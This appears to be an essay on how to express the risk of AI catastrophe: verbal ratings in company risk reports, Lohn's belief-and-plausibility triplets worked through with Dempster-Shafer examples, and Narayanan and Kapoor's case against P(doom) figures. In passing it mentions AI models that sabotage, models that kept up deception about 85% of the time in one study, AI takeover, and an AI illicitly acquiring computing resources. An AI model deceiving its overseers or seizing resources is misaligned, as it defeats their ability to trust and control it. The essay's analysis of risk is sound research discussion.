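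The usual concern about false precision is a serious one when a company estimates its own risk. Headlines would soon quote a figure such as 0.3% without its caveats, and people would compare it with other companies' figures for differently defined harms.

### The case for giving one

Nobody can show that "very low" was wrong, since even a catastrophe would be compatible with it. Numbers would not help much with this, because a year without a catastrophe would barely favour a forecast of 1 in 10,000 over one of 1 in 100. But they would let readers check whether the parts add up to the total, and whether METR and Anthropic really agree.

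A word without a defined range can also cover very different levels of risk. If Anthropic rates a risk "low" again in its next report, that risk could have grown tenfold in the meantime. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February summary table only sorts the risks into rough levels.

Wide numerical bands would answer most objections from both sides. For example, Anthropic could define "very low" as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and "low" as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Bands this wide imply very little precision, but would still separate the two columns of the table above. Team members who disagreed could each name a band, and Anthropic could publish the spread.

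A rating is also more useful when it determines what happens next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires risk reports to include a threat-by-threat assessment, an overall assessment and an explanation of why the benefits justify the risks. None of its rules for these reports depends on whether a risk is "very low" or "low", but a "high" rating can have consequences. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and wants to go ahead partly because its competitors' systems are risky anyway, it must publish an analysis of those competitors. Its board must also approve the report if that argument plays a major role. However, the policy does not define how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as high.

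The same policy is much more exact about abilities. For instance, it defines a dramatic acceleration in AI progress as models achieving in one year what would otherwise have taken two, which Anthropic can at least try to measure.

METR's reviews show that a verbal rating can have a clear meaning without a probability. METR calls a flaw "minor" if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, "significant" if it adds meaningful uncertainty but the conclusion still holds, and "critical" if it is likely to change the conclusion. Anthropic could also define its risk ratings by their consequences. For example, it could call a risk "low" only if it would still release the model without further safeguards.

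OpenAI came closer to this when, according to Axios, it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. "Cannot rule out" has no number either, and taken literally it would apply to almost anything, so OpenAI must have had some cut-off in mind. But readers at least know that the company slowed the release once the model passed that cut-off.

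## A proposal to replace probability with belief and plausibility

Anthropic's team could not agree on a precise probability of sabotage, so it published a word instead of a number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests asking experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much they don't know. P(doom) is an informal name for someone's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would still ask experts for P(doom), but alongside the three questions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and want governments to disregard such numbers.

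### A die with three unseen faces

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces: one has a star and two are blank. The other three could have anything on them. There are three reasonable answers to the question of whether the next roll will show a star:

| Measure | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1/6 | One face certainly has a star |
| Probability | 1/3 | One of the three faces you have seen has a star |
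| Plausibility | 4/6 | Only two faces certainly have no star |

Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. If you saw the other three faces, belief and plausibility would both equal the probability.

Chance determines which face of a die comes up, but uncertainty about what is on its unseen faces comes from ignorance. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance. For example, he cites a study in which AI models kept up a deception about 85% of the time. That rate covers one kind of behaviour, but experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive people or how society would respond.

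Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet of numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and plausibility is 1 − N.

### Two meanings of 25%

To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates C/(C + N), so very different triplets can give the same probability. Another method, the pignistic rule, divides the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes, as *Application of belief functions to medical image segmentation* (2022) explains. The table compares the two methods for three of Lohn's triplets.

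| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's probability | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and thinks that whether a catastrophe happens is a matter of chance, with a probability of one in four. An expert with the second knows almost nothing, and the little evidence available is mostly against a catastrophe. A government that heard "25%" from both would not learn that research could completely change the second expert's mind but could not change the first's.

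Lohn includes the third triplet because some experts may say "25%" when they mean belief. But it also shows a flaw in his formula, which turns weak evidence for a catastrophe into a probability of 100% if there is no evidence against it. The formula gives no answer for complete ignorance, since 0/0 is undefined. Under the pignistic rule, the first two triplets have different probabilities.

Many people who use subjective probabilities would say that a confidence rating, not the 25% itself, is meant to show how much someone knows. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares a probability to the word "no", which is a fine answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, after dozens of excellent studies, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever suggested. Lohn's triplet conveys more than a confidence rating because it shows whether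 someone is less than certain because of evidence against the claim or because of a lack of evidence.

That distinction could help to show what people disagree about. Lohn shows that the sceptical and concerned forecasters, whose initial estimates differed by a factor of 250, could have had the same 0.05% belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked them whether this was so, but Lohn doubts it, given the arguments each side made.

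### Two witnesses who disagree

Belief functions, the mathematics behind Lohn's proposal, come from work by Arthur Dempster that Glenn Shafer developed into a full theory in 1976. They are most useful when there is evidence about how far to trust a source but none about the event itself. In Lohn's example, Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her accusation justifies 80% belief in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

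If there was only one murderer, the witnesses can't both be reliable. Lohn calculates just the first row of this table, but the others follow in the same way if each witness's reliability is independent of the other's:

| Peacock | Scarlett | Weight | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum did it |
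| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | Nothing |
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Impossible |

Dempster's rule discards the 0.60 weight on the impossible case and divides the other weights by their total, 0.40. The result is 0.5 for Mustard, 0.375 for Plum and 0.125 undecided. Belief in Mustard's guilt is therefore 50%, and its plausibility is 62.5%.

The appendix to Lohn's brief follows the same steps for two AI experts with the triplets [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The weights that support catastrophe sum to 0.0762 and the conflict is 0.0261, so belief in catastrophe is 0.0762/(1 − 0.0261), or 0.078, as Lohn reports. Applying the same procedure to the witnesses, with triplets [0.8, 0, 0.2] and [0, 0.75, 0.25], again gives 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125.

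Ordinary probability theory needs an extra assumption about what unreliable witnesses say. If they name one of the two suspects at random, and the suspects were equally likely to be guilty at the start, Bayes's rule gives Mustard a 56.25% chance of guilt. This is exactly halfway between the belief and the plausibility that he is guilty. Dempster's rule avoids the assumption, but it gives the jury a range instead of a single number.

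Another method, Yager's rule, counts the conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. The triplet for Mustard becomes [0.2, 0.15, 0.65], with a plausibility of 85%. The choice of rule matters for AI experts too. Lohn imagines two who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and combines their views in several ways:

| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Combined triplet |
|---|---|---|
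| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | [0.32, 0, 0.68] |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | [0.042, 0.958, 0] |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] |
| The same, but the analyst trusts each expert only 30% | Dempster | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] |
| The same, but the analyst trusts each expert only 30% | Logarithmic pooling | [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] |

The combined belief ranges from 3% to 32%. Most of that difference comes from what the experts meant by the remainder, which an analyst could find out by asking them.

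It is harder to settle whether the experts are independent. Dempster's and Yager's rules treat each expert as a new source of evidence. If ten experts were each 15% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, the combined belief would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. That would make sense if each had discovered something different, but not if all ten had read the same papers. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average, for experts who share their evidence. AI experts share much of their evidence, so logarithmic pooling will often be the better choice.

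### Two doctors and a brain tumour

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In his example, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) works through the result. The conflicting pairs of diagnoses have a total weight of 0.9999. The doctors agree only on the tumour, which has a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule divides this weight by 1 − 0.9999 to get 1, making the tumour certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour a one-in-a-million chance.

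Defenders of Dempster's rule usually blame the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a weight of exactly zero, and if both were right to do so, the tumour is the only diagnosis left. Lohn points out that when there is no ignorance, the rule gives the same answer as Bayes's theorem, so probability theory has the same problem. According to *DSmT*, which promotes a rival method, Haenni, a defender of the rule, called the example misleading but solved only a modified version of it.

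One remedy in *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) is to discount each source for unreliability before combining them. If each doctor is 90% reliable, meningitis and concussion get about 47% each, the tumour gets 1%, and 5% is undecided. Here, a small doubt about each doctor is enough to produce a sensible answer.

Strange results can have causes other than a high level of conflict. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) describes a case in which two equally reliable doctors disagree and Dempster's rule returns the first doctor's opinion unchanged. In a version with invented numbers, the first doctor gives 60% to meningitis and 40% to "meningitis or concussion". The second gives 50% to a tumour, 30% to "meningitis or concussion" and 20% to ignorance. Half the weight is in conflict, and after the division the answer is again 60% and 40%.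 The second doctor has no influence because the first ruled out a tumour completely.

AI experts rarely rule anything out completely, so such extreme results should be uncommon. But Lohn accepts that having several rules with strange and varied results is "an important shortcoming". An analyst who wanted a particular answer could choose a rule that gave it.

### No agreed rule for action

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a government could prevent it for $50 billion. The government's expert gives the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. What the government should do depends on how it treats the ignorance:

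| Treatment of ignorance | Expected loss | Pay for prevention? |
|---|---|---|
| As if no catastrophe would happen | $1 billion | No |
| Left out, as in Lohn's formula | $250 billion | Yes |
| Split equally | $499 billion | Yes |
| As if the catastrophe would happen | $997 billion | Yes |

Shafer's 1976 book did not cover decisions. Many researchers have since proposed ways to make decisions using belief functions. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reviews these methods and finds none clearly best. Its example compares four investments using five standard rules for choosing when nothing is known about the future. Each investment comes out best under at least one rule.

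When someone who is ignorant assigns equal probability to every outcome, the answer depends on how they list the outcomes. In Denœux's example, an investor divides one economic scenario into two, with and without life on Mars, and this changes the best investment. Similarly, an expert who knows nothing about a risk and lists only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gets a 50% chance of catastrophe. Listing catastrophes caused by misuse and by misalignment as separate outcomes raises that chance to 67%.

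The government could also take a weighted average of the best and worst cases. In the example, it should pay if it gives the worst case a weight of more than about 5%. But the triplet doesn't determine this weight, and choosing one amounts to choosing a probability between 0.1% and 99.7%. The decision therefore still depends on the kind of probability Lohn wanted to supplement, and the official has to provide it instead of the expert.

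Lohn can reply that somebody accountable for the choice should decide how to treat the ignorance. An expert who reports 25% has already made that decision, perhaps without noticing, whereas a triplet leaves it open. Lohn also says his main aim is to describe and communicate risk better, and he would let policymakers keep using probabilities.

### How people would read "plausible"

The experiments on "likely" suggest that using everyday words such as "belief" and "plausibility" is a disadvantage, though Lohn counts it as an advantage. Readers tend to keep their own meaning for a word even when someone gives them an official one. In conversation, a "plausible" story is one that may well be true, but under Lohn's definition any claim with no evidence against it is 100% plausible, however little evidence supports it. A headline that called human extinction "99.7% plausible" would frighten people,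 though the expert behind it might have almost no evidence either way.

Lohn expects some "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and thinks they may motivate more aggressive policy. That is reasonable if officials act because they understand how little anyone knows, but if they act because they read a plausibility of 99.7% as a probability, they are making the same kind of mistake as Kennedy did with "a fair chance". Always printing the belief beside the plausibility would help. A belief of 0.1% with a plausibility of 99.7% means much the same as Kent's unmodified "possible", but also lets the reader see why the expert did not give odds.

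People can express judgements in this form. In Curley's (2007) *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, volunteers used a belief function to show how far evidence supported claims in imaginary legal cases. The study did not test whether officials could understand such judgements when reading them. Lohn concedes that analysts have had more practice with probabilities, so their triplets may be less accurate. Triplets would also be harder to check, because an expert who answers [0, 0, 1] to everything can never be wrong.

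### The case for giving no probability

Somebody still has to make up the three numbers in a triplet. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but argue that nobody can justify a particular figure for extinction by AI well enough for a government to restrict people's freedom because of it.

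Insurers can justify their figures with past cases. The estimated risk of a car accident may vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer compares, but that is accurate enough to set a premium. Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI through comparisons with extinct animals and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can learn nothing from these comparisons about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

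A good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has caused a catastrophe on Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

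A forecaster's record on other questions gives almost no evidence of whether to trust their estimates of tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the exact probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. Scoring would therefore not reveal that a forecaster had been giving 1% for every one-in-a-million risk.

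They suspect that forecasters exaggerate the risk, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters. They say that if officials must use somebody's estimates, superforecasters' are better than AI experts'. That advice looks weaker now that the superforecasters have turned out to be worse than the experts at predicting AI progress, though this does not show who is right about extinction.

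Numbers can also mislead people who don't know where they come from. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* notes that a television viewer who hears an investment strategist say "50/50" about a disaster will naturally take it for an estimate of how likely the disaster is, when it describes the strategist's own degree of belief. Some safety researchers refuse to give a number for a similar reason. Neel Nanda, quoted in *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”*, thinks that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are. A commenter on the same post replied that anyone working to prevent an AI takeover should have a model that gives at least a rough probability of one.

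### Decisions and the probabilities they imply

Governments have to decide whether to act even if nobody gives them a probability. The $5 billion safeguard in the earlier example, which would halve the risk of a million deaths, is worth its cost if that risk is above 1 in 1,000. A government that rejects the safeguard after weighing costs against benefits has therefore judged the risk to be lower than that, whether or not it says so.

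Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, makes this argument against Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman points out that they recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible" and that suit "a range of possible estimates", which leaves open what range they mean. They also say that restricting AI development is "likely" to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), asked how they could know this if the uncertainty was as deep as they claimed.

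They had partly answered this in advance by arguing that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the estimate behind the restriction. A government that follows this principle can reject a safeguard without judging the risk to be low, so its decision need not imply a probability. But the principle doesn't help much when people also disagree about whose freedom is at stake. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else would ask the companies to show that the risk is small.

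Hickman's best argument is that numbers make reasoning easier to check, and one of her examples shows this by accident. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day, which they give a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because the attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total estimate. Nobody could have found this mistake if she had written "remote", "unlikely" and "more concerned" instead of giving numbers.

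Her other example is less relevant, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts on questions that have an answer within months and many earlier cases to compare with. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus's forecast rose from 34% to 45% and then to 70%, while President Biden spoke of a "distinct possibility". The numbers were clearly more informative than his phrase, but this was a question of that kind, with many earlier invasions for comparison.

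Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that regulators often act on risks that nobody can calculate precisely, such as pandemics. He recommends choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, an approach called maximin, whenever a new technology poses a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. This rule still requires a rough probability, because somebody has to judge which risks are nontrivial. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* calls a similar move "the nontrivial probability gambit", in which a writer asserts that some enormous outcome has at least a 1% chance and relies on its size to complete the argument. Maximin also gives no clear answer if, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, restrictions could make extinction more likely.

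Tokson also thinks experts can use partial precedents to estimate each part of the risk, then multiply the estimates. For example, companies have often failed to keep their employees' aims in line with their own, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. These precedents make the danger easier to take seriously, but it is hard to see how experts could use them to tell a 1% risk from a 10% one.

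### What each side has said since

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. In April 2025 they published a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They did not try to quantify the probabilities, and proposed instead that governments treat reducing the uncertainty as a goal in itself and make society more resilient. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a research organisation that will measure how far AI can automate AI research. They now call advanced AI "transformative" and still treat resilience as central. Resilience is easier to defend without a probability because measures such as good hospital backup systems are useful whatever causes the next emergency.

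Some forecasters have moved towards Lohn's position. He reports that the researchers who ran the 2022 tournament and the study of sceptical and concerned forecasters wrote in 2025 that alternatives to probability, such as belief functions, deserve more weight.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises a more radical doubt that also applies to Lohn's proposal. It argues that probability loses much of its meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes, and that many AI harms are ones nobody has imagined. Belief functions also start from a complete list of outcomes. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" always make a complete list, but an expert can't assess the evidence for a route to catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

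*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* reaches a conclusion close to Narayanan and Kapoor's from the opposite assumption, that people reason perfectly with Bayes's rule. If two theories both predict that nothing terrible will happen for now, each safe year fits both equally well, and people keep whatever probabilities they started with. The essay claims that even a thousand safe years would not bring those probabilities closer. This is true only if the more pessimistic theory gives those thousand safe years the same probability as the other does. If it gives a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, a thousand safe years would count against it by about 23,000 to 1.

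The essay's remedy is for the two sides to agree on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources. They must also agree in advance on what the event would mean, because the same news could otherwise push their estimates further apart. If a new model discovers many software flaws, for example, one side may see an AI that is advancing faster than humans can control it, and the other a warning that will finally get governments to act.
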